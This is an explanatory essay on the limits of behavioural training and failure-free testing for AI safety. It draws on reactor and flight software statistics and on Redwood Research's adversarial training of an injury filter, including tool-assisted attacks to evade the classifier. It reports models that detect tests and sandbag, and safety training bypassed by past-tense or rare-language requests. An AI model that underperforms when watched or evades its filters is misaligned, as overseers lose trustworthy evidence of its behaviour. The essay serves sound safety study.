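# Why training AI systems to avoid known failures cannot guarantee how they behave, and what this means for high-stakes use

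## What training against known failures does, and what it leaves open

AI systems such as chat assistants learn their behaviour from data. Nobody writes the rules by which they answer, so developers can't read those rules to check that a system won't give a dangerous answer. Instead, they mostly make these systems safer by looking for bad behaviour in the outputs, training the model against it, and testing the result, and they repeat this until the tests look good enough.

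Training against known failures lowers the failure rate, but it does not show that failures nobody thought of, or failures too rare to turn up in a test, are gone. For many uses that hardly matters, because an occasional bad answer does little harm and someone can fix it later. It matters a lot in a high-stakes setting, meaning a use in which a single failure can do unacceptable or irreversible harm, so a good average is not enough. Hospitals, regulators and developers then have to decide how far to rely on a record of training and tests that found no failures.

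### How behavioural training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research by more than 100 experts, describes how developers usually train a model. They first train it on huge amounts of text, images or audio, which gives it broad knowledge. They then shape it for use in a second stage, called post-training. One of the main tools in this stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers "reward" the outputs they want and "penalise" the ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification.

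Behavioural training changes a model by rewarding or penalising its outputs on chosen inputs, without directly setting how it works inside. The developers draw a batch of inputs, let the model produce an output for each, and give every output a numerical score, which serves as the reward. The score may come from human raters, from a second model that imitates them, or from a program that checks the answer. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numerical settings that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that high-scoring outputs become slightly more probable and low-scoring ones slightly less. After many rounds, the average score on inputs like the sampled ones goes up.

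Training uses scores only for the inputs and outputs that were sampled, so nothing directly constrains what the model does with other inputs. Training still affects those inputs, because every input runs through the same weights. The changes often carry over well, and training would be close to worthless if they didn't, but developers can't ensure this and only find out afterwards whether it happened. Outputs that were never sampled pose the same problem. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of whether models disclose their own failures, points out that reward cannot strengthen an action, even a good one, that has dropped out of the samples altogether.

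Patients of a hypothetical hospital type their symptoms into a triage assistant, which tells them to stay at home, see a doctor this week, come in today or call an ambulance. In early trials it sometimes tells people with signs of a heart attack to stay at home. This is a specified failure, a kind of bad behaviour that developers have named and can recognise, so they can train and test against it. The developers collect several thousand descriptions of heart attacks, have doctors score the assistant's replies, and penalise every "stay at home". They then run a behavioural test, which is any test that judges a system only by what it does on a finite set of inputs. The assistant responds correctly to all 520 new descriptions in the test.

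### Three inferences that people run together

The hospital would now like to say that the assistant will not send a patient who is having a heart attack home. Its evidence is a record of training against that failure and 520 good answers. Whether this evidence supports the claim depends on what the model learned. It may have learned something close to the medical rule, or it may have learned to link phrases like "crushing pain in my left arm" with the word "ambulance". Either would produce the same answers on descriptions written by the same doctors.

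Kaur (2026) calls the wider property structural safety and the narrower one behavioural safety in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper about tests in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave. There is decent evidence that a model can have the narrower property without the wider one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who got round safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, and note that using a language uncommon in the training data can have the same effect. Those researchers were trying to break the safeguards, but a patient can change the tense with no such intent, for example by writing that last night "it felt like someone was sitting on me".

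Even if training has stopped the hospital's assistant from sending heart attack patients home, the assistant may still give bad advice. It could avoid that failure by telling everyone to call an ambulance. Developers can penalise needless ambulance calls too, but avoiding both failures still doesn't ensure sound advice for a particular patient. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that the objective a model trains on tends to cover only part of what its developers want. They also report a study of training for warmth, which a hospital might well ask for. Language models given extra training to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, stayed close to those of more reliable models.

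Behaviour outside the training objective can also change without anyone intending it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, models differed from one retraining to the next in how readily they disclosed failures, because the objective didn't cover disclosure. The experiments used controlled tasks, so they don't show how common this is in deployed systems. If it happens there, two versions of the triage assistant could both score perfectly on heart attacks but differ in whether they admit to a patient that their earlier advice was wrong.

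The last step, from "passed the test" to "safe in use", has three requirements, according to Kaur. The test has to be large enough to separate a real difference from noise, its inputs have to represent the ones users will send, and a pass has to reflect some property that holds beyond the particular questions in the test. Kaur supports the second requirement with an extreme scenario in which all the failures sit in a region that the test almost never reaches and real users reach nearly all the time. The test finds no failures, but the system fails constantly in use. Any reassurance from a clean test therefore depends on an assumption that links the test inputs to the real ones, because without one the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

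Bengio and colleagues describe a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies. That figure counts all the interactions, so it doesn't show how often the replies were unsafe or ambiguous. Safety in use also depends on things that a test of the model doesn't measure, such as whether a nurse sees the advice before the patient acts on it.

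### How the inferences break

Most simply, a system can fail in a way that nobody listed. The developers of the triage assistant thought of heart attacks, but they may not have thought of the patient who gets her answer and then asks how many of her husband's heart pills to take in the meantime. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that this problem has no complete solution for general-purpose systems. The range of possible inputs and outputs is effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover it, and nobody can supply the denominator needed to calculate a failure probability.

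Other failures are on the list but too rare to sample. If every answer has the same probability p of being a failure, independently of the others, then the chance that n answers all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public collection of harmful requests called AdvBench:

- With a true failure rate of 1 in 100, a clean run happens 0.5% of the time.
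- With 1 in 1,000, it happens 59% of the time.
- With 1 in 10,000, it happens 95% of the time.

The triage assistant's perfect score is therefore good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but only weak evidence that it is below 1 in 1,000. If 10,000 people with heart attacks write to it over some years, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean that ten of them stay at home.

The test is weaker than even these figures suggest, because test prompts usually come in families of similar wording, and similar prompts tend to succeed or fail together. In one of Kaur's illustrations, with families of 25 and a modest correlation inside each, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. Model outputs are also partly random, so the same description can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*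 (2026) notes that safety evaluations often draw only one output per input, and that even the few hundred some evaluations draw are probably too few. Such evaluations can miss very rare and very harmful behaviour, the probability of which is usually called "tail risk".

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers used in training or testing and those the system receives in use. Kaur measured one instance by comparing two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chat systems. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. Kaur cautions that the queries came from ordinary use, and that real attacks might look much more like the test sets. For the hospital, shift would also build up over time as new drugs come out, new illnesses spread, and some patients learn which words get them an ambulance.

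Models can also pick up signs that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and this may change what they do. The triage assistant's test cases tend to describe one complaint in full sentences, with no typing errors and no frightened follow-up question. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell tests from real use, and that some have performed worse in evaluations than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. They add that behaviour in such experiments may not carry over to real deployment. The triage assistant could behave differently in tests without any plan to deceive, if it tended to be extra careful with anything that resembled an exam question.

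This differs from ordinary distribution shift in that more testing of the same kind barely helps. Kaur argues that if a model switches to a single policy once it infers that it is under test, all its test answers pass through that one switch, so no number of answers can carry more information about the model than the switch lets through.

### Average case and worst case, low stakes and high stakes

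How much a hospital should worry about this depends on how much harm a failure would do. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average performance over a long period matters, where "long" means much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system.

Suppose the hospital also uses AI to word its appointment reminders. If the patients change, the reminders may get worse for a while. Staff notice, the developers retrain the system on the new cases, and the bad weeks do little harm in total. Distribution shift is then a temporary nuisance. Developers can train on the decisions that actually come up and don't have to foresee the tricky ones, so they only need good average-case performance, which is how well the system does across the inputs it typically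 receives.

Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, k the number of decisions before the system has learned from a failure, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as intended, on the order of ρk√T. For a million reminders, with a delay of one decision and a loss of at most one unit each, that is about a thousand units, or a tenth of a percent of the million that could have been lost. For a million triage decisions, with a death as the unit, the same formula allows roughly a thousand deaths. Christiano says explicitly that the bound is meaningful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake. The proof also requires a simpler mathematical setting than neural networks, for which he expects a similar result on heuristic grounds.

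He also doesn't claim that low stakes make a situation safe. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, things could still go badly wrong through thousands of small steps, none of which matters much by itself.

In a high-stakes setting, the relevant measure is worst-case performance, which is how badly the system does on the input it handles worst. Even a tiny chance of failure on a strange input can outweigh a million good answers.

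### Christiano's three routes to worst-case performance

In 2018 Christiano described three kinds of technique that might deliver this. One is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and then training the model on them. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues did this with a filter for descriptions of injury. The hope is that if a determined search finds no failures, none remain, but the search may have missed some. Christiano imagines a world in which finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The twenty-fifth then takes a little over a year to find, and the thirty-fifth more than a thousand years. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it keeps producing failures that the search did not reach. Even if a search did find every failure, the developers would have no way of knowing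 that it had.

Transparency means looking inside a model to see why it answers as it does. Christiano distinguishes benign failures, in which a system handles something new badly, from malign ones, in which it keeps acting competently but toward a goal nobody intended. He argues that training makes a model competent only at things it exercises during training, so whatever machinery would drive a malign failure must already be running on the training inputs, under other conditions, and researchers could use transparency to look for it there. He calls this argument subtle and easy to get wrong. He also warns against simply training away whatever transparency reveals, since many rounds of that could remove the failures people can interpret and leave the ones they can't. Bengio and colleagues still describe current techniques for explaining model outputs as unreliable.

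Verification aims to prove mathematically that no input makes the system behave badly. Proving anything about a large model is very hard, and a proof also needs an exact definition of "badly". Christiano thought that defining it looked, at first sight, like the less fixable problem. Whether the triage assistant has sent home someone having a heart attack, for example, depends on the state of that person's arteries, which a formula about text can't capture. Christiano suggested partial workarounds, such as using a slow but trusted model of a human overseer as the standard for a faster model.

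Christiano saw no decisive obstacle to any of the three and expected them to work best together. But he was optimistic only about malign failures, and thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign ones in the worst case. This limit is a problem for the triage assistant because the failure most likely to kill a patient, misreading an odd description, is benign in his sense.

### Showing that something is absent

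A developer can show that a model is able to pass a medical exam by having it pass one. Showing that it never tells a patient having a heart attack to stay home is harder, because the developer has to account for every patient who might ever write to it. Navaie considers this asymmetry central to the difference between capability and safety research. Capability research shows that a system can do something, while safety research has to show that nobody can make it do something, whether by attacking it, by moving it to new conditions or by accident.

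Navaie rightly separates this from the contrast between average and worst case, since a study can get one right and the other wrong. It can look for hazards but report only how its attacks did on average, or target the worst case but report only successes. When both demands apply, a result of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because the safety claim has to rule out those failures.

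Kaur adds that the strength of the evidence from a clean run depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that no prompt can get a certain output from the model, one reproducible counterexample refutes it, and a clean run is almost no evidence for it. A clean run can be strong evidence about how often something happens. After 520 clean answers, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of almost 14. The factor is only 1.3 for 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000, and the odds barely change for 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000.

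Kaur adds that at a rate of 1 in 100 the clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure, by a factor of 1.4. This is correct but less striking than it sounds, because both results are evidence for the lower rate. At 1 in 100, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so even a run with only one suggests the rate is lower.

### How strong the claim is

The lack of a guarantee does not make failure likely. The triage assistant may never send home a patient who is having a heart attack, even if its developers cannot show that it never will. Hospitals have no such guarantee for the nurses who answer their telephone lines either, and a hospital that required one would have to close its line.

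The training still appears to have helped. The assistant used to make a dangerous mistake often enough for people to notice, and now it gets 520 cases out of 520 right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying how models work internally, calls behavioural methods essential for quick development and a first safety screening, while acknowledging that results on a finite test set don't establish the mechanism behind a behaviour. Navaie compares the situation to clinical research, where trials cannot cover every kind of patient or remove all risk, but still make claims about a treatment far more reliable than unstructured practice would. However, Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that training and testing had not brought failure rates down to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

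A hospital that wants more than a good test score can ask the developers to certify the assistant, which means establishing, by proof or sufficient statistical evidence, that a failure rate is below a stated bound under stated conditions. Or it can ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. A safety case can rely on safeguards outside the model, such as a nurse who reads every "stay at home" message before it is sent. Some heart attacks will still get past both the assistant and the nurse. The risk that remains after all safeguards are in place is called the residual risk. Whether it is acceptable depends partly on the alternative for those patients, which might be a two-hour telephone queue.

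## Aircraft and reactor software: how much failure-free testing a safety claim needs

The triage assistant answered 520 descriptions of heart attacks correctly, which is only weak evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Engineers who build software for aircraft and nuclear reactors faced the same problem decades ago and worked out how many failure-free tests would be enough. The statistics of testing apply to any system that testers judge only by its outputs. They therefore apply to language models too, even though the engineers have the advantage of programs that people wrote line by line and can read.

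### The basic bound

The bound starts from the formula behind Kaur's figures for 520 prompts, (1 − p)ⁿ for the chance of n clean tests in a row. A tester who wants to claim that the failure probability is below p chooses a small number α, and makes n so large that a system with failure probability p would have only a chance α of passing every test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives n = ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ −ln α / p

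The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. For α = 0.05, which statisticians call 95% confidence, −ln α is very nearly 3, so the tester needs about 3/p clean tests. For 99% confidence she needs about 4.6/p. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate both for engineers who assess critical software:

| Claimed failure probability per test | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
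|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

The triage assistant gave 520 clean answers, so the rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 3/520, or about 1 in 170. The hospital needs almost six times as many descriptions to claim a limit of 1 in 1,000, and almost sixty times as many to claim 1 in 10,000.

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would get through 3,000 tests only one time in 20. It can easily be misread as a 95% chance that the system is good enough, which it does not by itself mean. But *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) shows that testers may read the figure as a probability about the system if they begin by treating every failure rate p between 0 and 1 as equally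 likely, and that this changes the number of tests they need by just one.

### Flight software and the million-year test

In 1993, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of reasoning to life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers had traditionally asked for such systems to have a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. A probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight corresponds to one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for that failure is 1.14 million years when testing one unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such equipment rarely allows more than ten.

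Those figures understate the testing needed, because they give the average wait for a first failure, which is too short to support a confident claim. By the 3/p rule, 95% confidence requires 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or about 3.4 million years.

Testers can sometimes run a program faster than real time. They can save little time with flight control software, which takes in about ten inputs a second and so has 360,000 chances to fail in a ten-hour flight. But Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement would take only 1.3 years. The triage assistant is closer to the second system, since its developers can run thousands of copies at once and test them on descriptions all night.

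Somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than producing the answer. If a doctor needs two minutes per case, 30,000 cases take 1,000 hours of doctors' time. Three million cases, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million, take 100,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, which then vote on each output. They concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that the versions fail independently enough. The same difficulty applies to layered safeguards on AI models.

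### Finding and fixing faults

In practice, testers run a program until it fails, programmers fix the fault, and the testers start again. This is the closest parallel in older engineering to training an AI model against the failures its developers have found. Statisticians had built "reliability growth models" that use the record of past failures to estimate the latest version's reliability. If these estimates were accurate enough, engineers could stop testing long before the million years were up.

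Butler and Finelli tried this on data that Nagel and Skrivan had collected from six programs. In program A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages of bug removal. This cut the probability by a factor of almost 1,300, but at ten inputs a second the program would still fail about every two minutes. The flight requirement works out to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

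They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure probability. On that line, each bug removed cuts the failure probability to about a quarter, and the program meets the requirement after 23 are removed. Finding the 23rd would take about 10¹⁴ test inputs, or 340,000 years. The other five programs would need 9 to 58 bugs removed, and finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

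The waits between bugs grow because random testing tends to find the common faults first and leave the rare ones. A fault that affects one input in a thousand turns up after about a thousand tests on average, and one that affects one in a billion takes about a billion. On A1's fitted line, each bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before, a steeper increase than the doubling Christiano imagined. The last bug also has to be nearly as rare as the target failure rate, so waiting for it takes nearly as long as testing for that rate directly. For A1, the wait is 340,000 years instead of 1.14 million, about a third as long.

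The line deserves little trust because it is based on six points and extrapolated over another eleven orders of magnitude. Over the last three recorded steps, each fix removed only about a third of the remaining failures, a much slower pace than the line assumes. But Butler and Finelli's conclusion doesn't depend on the forecast, because they found the testing impractical even in the growth model's best case, where the trend continues all the way down.

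Developers who look for a neural network's failures by sampling ordinary inputs also wait longer and longer to find each new one. But a programmer who repairs A1 changes a few lines and removes one bug, whereas retraining a network adjusts weights that it uses to process every input. If the triage assistant's developers penalise it for sending home a patient who felt "someone sitting on me", they may also fix its answers to thousands of other odd descriptions of chest pressure. The failure rate could then fall much faster than any line fitted to A1.

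The failure rate could also rise. The models trained to sound warm, for example, started to make errors that nobody had trained into them. A retrained network doesn't have a fixed set of faults that testers remove one at a time, so there is no good reason to expect its failure rate to fall smoothly.

Ordinary software has some of this problem too. The UK's Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, in *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), warned that the effects of a change are much less predictable in computer systems than in conventional electrical and mechanical ones. But a programmer can at least read the change and see which parts of the program it touches. With a retrained network, developers mostly have to test again, because the old version's failure-free tests are only weak evidence about the new one. The 3/p rule applies to the version they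 release, however they arrived at it.

### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Hospitals and airlines care less about a system's failure rate than about whether it will get through the coming year without failing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if people know almost nothing about a system beforehand and then see it run for t hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of running another t hours without failure.

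The derivation takes one line. Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour, and assume it is constant, so that the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Near ignorance here means a flat prior, in which every value of λ from zero upwards is equally plausible before the test. After t clean hours, the probability density for λ is t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) over that density:

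∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · t·e^(−λt) dλ = t / 2t = 1/2

The same calculation gives a probability of t/(t + s) that software that has run for t hours without failing will run for another s hours without failing. To be 99% sure that it won't fail in the next ten hours, engineers need 990 failure-free hours of testing. To reduce the chance of failure in those ten hours to 10⁻⁹, they need about 10¹⁰ failure-free hours, the same figure Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

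The even chance depends on the prior. Another common prior for expressing ignorance, with a density proportional to 1/√λ, gives more weight to low rates and raises the figure from 50% to 71%. People who already have good reason to think that a program may contain no faults at all can justify a still higher figure, and Ladkin and Littlewood point to later work that combines test results with such evidence. But when someone claims 10⁻⁹ after a few thousand hours of testing, nearly all of their confidence must predate the tests and needs its own justification.

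Confidence in aircraft software comes largely from how it is developed, including written requirements, reviews and code that an assessor can read. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes the large amount of safety-critical software in use as evidence that such methods work. The Advisory Committee agreed that computers had done well in safety-critical jobs, but added that the operating record was far too short to show that any of these systems was free of faults that could cause a catastrophe.

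Butler and Finelli's arithmetic shows that testing alone can't establish the reliability required of aircraft software, because a million-year test is impossible. It doesn't show that the software was bad. They did expect major disasters to become more frequent unless design and verification changed, but that was a forecast and doesn't follow from the arithmetic. The limit on testing is a bigger problem for a language model than for an autopilot, because an assessor has far less to read besides test results.

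### Reactor shutdown software

For some critical software, a safety claim is much easier to support with testing. A reactor's protection system monitors sensor readings and shuts the reactor down when they indicate a need to. Engineers call each of these occasions a demand, and they state the system's reliability as a probability of failure on demand. Demands are rare. If a reactor had one a year, observing 3,000 would take 3,000 years. But each demand is short, and testers can simulate as many as they want.

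Littlewood and Wright describe how this worked for one reactor's software-based protection system. The design requirement was a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The utility owned a simulator, and the parties agreed that it could produce demands statistically representative of real ones and that they could tell whether the system had handled each correctly. For each demand, the testers drew a type of event at random, such as a pipe break with loss of coolant, and then details such as the size and location of the break, using probabilities meant to match those of real operation. The plan was to run 5,000 demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that the system met the requirement.

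A failure rate of 1 in 1,000, though much higher than 10⁻⁹, was acceptable because the reactor had other lines of defence, most notably a simple secondary system with no software. If the reactor needs protection once a year, the software fails one time in 1,000, and the secondary system fails in one in 1,000 of those cases, the reactor goes unprotected about once in a million years. Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if a failure of the first system doesn't make a failure of the second more likely.

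Littlewood and Wright don't name the reactor, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 may not be for Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, but the arrangement matches. According to the Advisory Committee, Sizewell B has a software-based primary system and a hard-wired secondary one. Together they have prime responsibility for the first 30 minutes after a dangerous situation starts to develop, when operators cannot stop them from shutting the reactor down.

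The backup does not cover every fault. While engineers were still designing both systems, a minister told Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults and the secondary one against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). The software was therefore to be the only protection against the least likely faults. A modest reliability claim is tolerable there because such faults are rare. If one of them occurs once in 10,000 years and the software misses one demand in 1,000, the two coincide once in 10 million years on average.

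The engineers in effect arranged the plant so that testing could support the claim they needed to make about the software. The Advisory Committee recommended generally that safety cases require no more than the quite modest reliability that anyone can demonstrate for software. A hospital can do something similar by having a nurse read every "stay at home" message. The triage assistant then needs perhaps 3,000 clean cases rather than 3 million, provided the nurse catches most of what it misses.

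Littlewood and Wright report that, even for this modest claim, the regulator licensed the system on qualitative arguments and the utility volunteered the statistical test as an extra. British practice is still similar. In slides for the power company EDF Energy, Kuball (2024) describes a justification with two legs. The first examines how the manufacturer produced the system. In the second, the plant operator or its agent builds confidence independently, and testing on randomly generated demands is one option for doing so.

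Ashmore gives a good reason for wanting an estimate of software's failure rate, even one accurate only to within a factor of ten. He considers a plant where disaster can happen in two ways. In the first, the software and a mechanical backup both fail, and the backup's failure rate is 10⁻². In the second, a single component with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ fails. Engineers who assume the software is almost perfect will work on the single component. But if the software's failure rate is really 10⁻², the first kind of disaster has a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times that of the second, and they are improving the wrong part.

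### Testing again after a failure

If the system fails during the test, the engineers have to find and remove the fault. One failure in 6,636 demands would still support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, but a regulator is unlikely to license a reactor with a known fault in its protection software. After the fix, the engineers have to decide how long the next failure-free run should be.

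One proposal was to treat the repaired program as new and give it the same test again. Littlewood and Wright show that this can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the demands the program handled correctly before it failed. It also ignores the failure itself, and an early failure suggests poor work. If testers repeat the test often enough, any system that doesn't fail every time will eventually pass by luck, even if nobody repairs anything.

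Their first alternative counts all demands, including those before a failure. With a flat prior, engineers need 4,602 demands in total if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one and 8,402 if there are two. A program that fails on demand 1,000 must therefore handle another 5,635 correctly after the repair. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more, so a late failure makes the second test shorter than the first.

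Littlewood and Wright consider that too generous and prefer a second rule, which states the target as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. This also takes 4,602 failure-free demands at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on demand 4,602, the program must then pass 4,627 more, and the test after a failure is always longer than the original. They prefer predictions because 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, with no indication of how much higher. They argue that it would be rash to treat the rate as if it were 1 in 1,000.

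Both rules assume that the repair doesn't change the failure probability. This assumption is pessimistic because the repair probably helped, but it is also optimistic because it ignores the possibility that the repair introduced a new and worse fault. Littlewood and Wright admit that their model can't handle this possibility.

That gap is the main problem for a neural network. Retraining changes the whole system, so even the longer second test may be too short. The developers of the triage assistant can't reuse test descriptions they have trained it on, because good answers to those are no longer good evidence of how it will handle other patients. If they retrain every month and want to claim a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 each time, they need at least 3,000 new, representative descriptions a month.

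### What the bound assumes

The 3/p rule depends on how closely the test matches actual use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs must have the same distribution as future inputs, and that a "similar" distribution is not enough. They describe programs in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode, where the critical function routinely fails. The operating records omit maintenance sessions because nobody thinks they are relevant. If a new user's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the program fails in use, even though the recorded inputs and the new user's inputs differ only in that combination.

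A mismatch of this kind sets a minimum failure rate that no amount of testing will reveal. Suppose 1% of patients write in a way that never appears in the triage assistant's tests, and the assistant gives half of them the wrong advice. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1 in 200, even if it has passed a million tests.

For small programs, testers can avoid the sampling problem by trying every possible input. Software that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has about 134 million possible inputs, and Ashmore estimates that a modest 32-core computer could test them all within 24 hours. Software that reads patients' messages can't be tested this way, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, and patients write longer messages than that.

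Independence means that one result must not affect the chance of the next. Protection systems often meet this condition because they return to the same starting state after each demand, but sets of similarly worded test questions for language models often don't. If the triage assistant's 520 descriptions provide only as much evidence as 150 independent ones, as in Kaur's illustration, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 in 170 to 1 in 50.

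The system and its surroundings must also stay as they were during testing. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer was sure that it didn't depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. New instructions from the hospital or an update from the developer can change a language model's failure rate from one day to the next, so the count of failure-free tests has to start again.

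Finally, whoever judges the outputs has to catch every failure. If judges miss one failure in five at random, 3,750 tests provide as much evidence as 3,000 would with judges who miss none. But more tests don't help if the judges miss a whole class of failures. The reactor engineers could check each response against a clear requirement. Even so, checking can take most of the time. In Ashmore's experiments, a computer core ran about a million cases a second without checking the answers, but only 320 a second when it checked them. Doctors who read the triage assistant's replies are far slower, and they may disagree about whether "see a doctor this week" was a failure for a patient whose pain had gone by the time she wrote.

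## A filter trained to block descriptions of injury

Doctors may disagree about whether a triage assistant's reply was a failure, which makes a very low failure rate hard to reach or measure. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research chose a task that almost anyone can judge. Their system reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. It fails if the new sentence describes or implies a new physical injury to a person or animal, or makes an existing injury worse. Redwood chose injuries arbitrarily, as a simple stand-in for a catastrophe, to see how close to zero adversarial training could bring the system's failure rate.

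### The filter and its threshold

The system has two models. A generator, trained on fan fiction, proposes a sentence, and a smaller classifier estimates the probability that the sentence describes an injury. If the estimate is too high, the generator proposes new sentences until the classifier accepts one. The generator never changes, so safety depends entirely on the classifier.

Redwood paid contractors to label 166,210 training snippets, each with a story prompt and a proposed next sentence. Injuries are uncommon in ordinary stories, so the team favoured passages where they were likely. Contractors marked about 10% of the snippets as injurious. They could also answer "unsure", which counted as injurious in training.

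Redwood's classifier rejected any sentence with more than a roughly 0.2% estimated probability of describing an injury, whereas most classifiers would use a threshold of 50%. The team lowered the threshold as far as it could without making the stories noticeably worse. Raters who compared filtered and unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered one about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

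At this threshold, the classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. That is a minor problem for a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a filter that blocked a quarter of the triage assistant's sound advice would send many patients to a nurse unnecessarily. Ziegler and colleagues say more work is needed to determine whether such strict thresholds are practical in other open-ended tasks.

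### Three rounds of attacks

In the first round, contractors wrote their own snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's estimate. They could submit a snippet if the estimate was below 5% and they thought the snippet contained an injury. They produced 1,492 snippets for training, but other contractors who labelled these found an injury in only 46%.

In the second round, the language model GPT-3 reworded the snippets from the first, and the team kept the versions the classifier still accepted. This added 12,514 snippets, 21% of them injurious.

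For the third round, Redwood built a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the estimate. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the estimate. Contractors used it to rewrite snippets until the classifier no longer flagged the injury. They added 4,904 snippets, 62% of them injurious. The three rounds produced about 6,000 real failures for training the classifier.

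For the final comparison, the team trained four classifiers, each with the data from one more round than the last. Each time they added a round's data, they removed an equal number of ordinary snippets, so all four classifiers learned from the same amount of data. They tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets not selected for injuries, of which 2,447 were injurious.

| Classifier | Attack snippets added | Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected |
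|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 2 | 25.5% |
| + manual attacks | 1,492 | 3 | 27.0% |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 | 2 | 27.8% |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 4,904 | 2 | 24.5% |

Adversarial training made no visible difference on this test, but it about doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure when they attacked the classifiers. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the baseline classifier to 26 minutes for the final one. Without the tool, it rose from 20 minutes to 44.

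### What the ordinary test could detect

The ordinary test was too small to show whether adversarial training had helped. The baseline classifier missed two injuries. If training had halved the miss rate, the final classifier would still have missed two or more about a quarter of the time. If training had doubled the miss rate, the final classifier would have missed two or fewer nearly a quarter of the time. A result of two misses is therefore consistent with either change.

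The 3/p rule for failure-free tests has a counterpart for tests with failures. For two misses, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the miss rate p at which the classifier would have only a 5% chance of missing two or fewer:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)·p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² = 0.05

With n = 2,447, p is about 0.26%, or 1 in 390. With two misses, the 3 in the rule in effect becomes 6.3. The observed rate was 1 in 1,224, so the true rate could be about three times as high.

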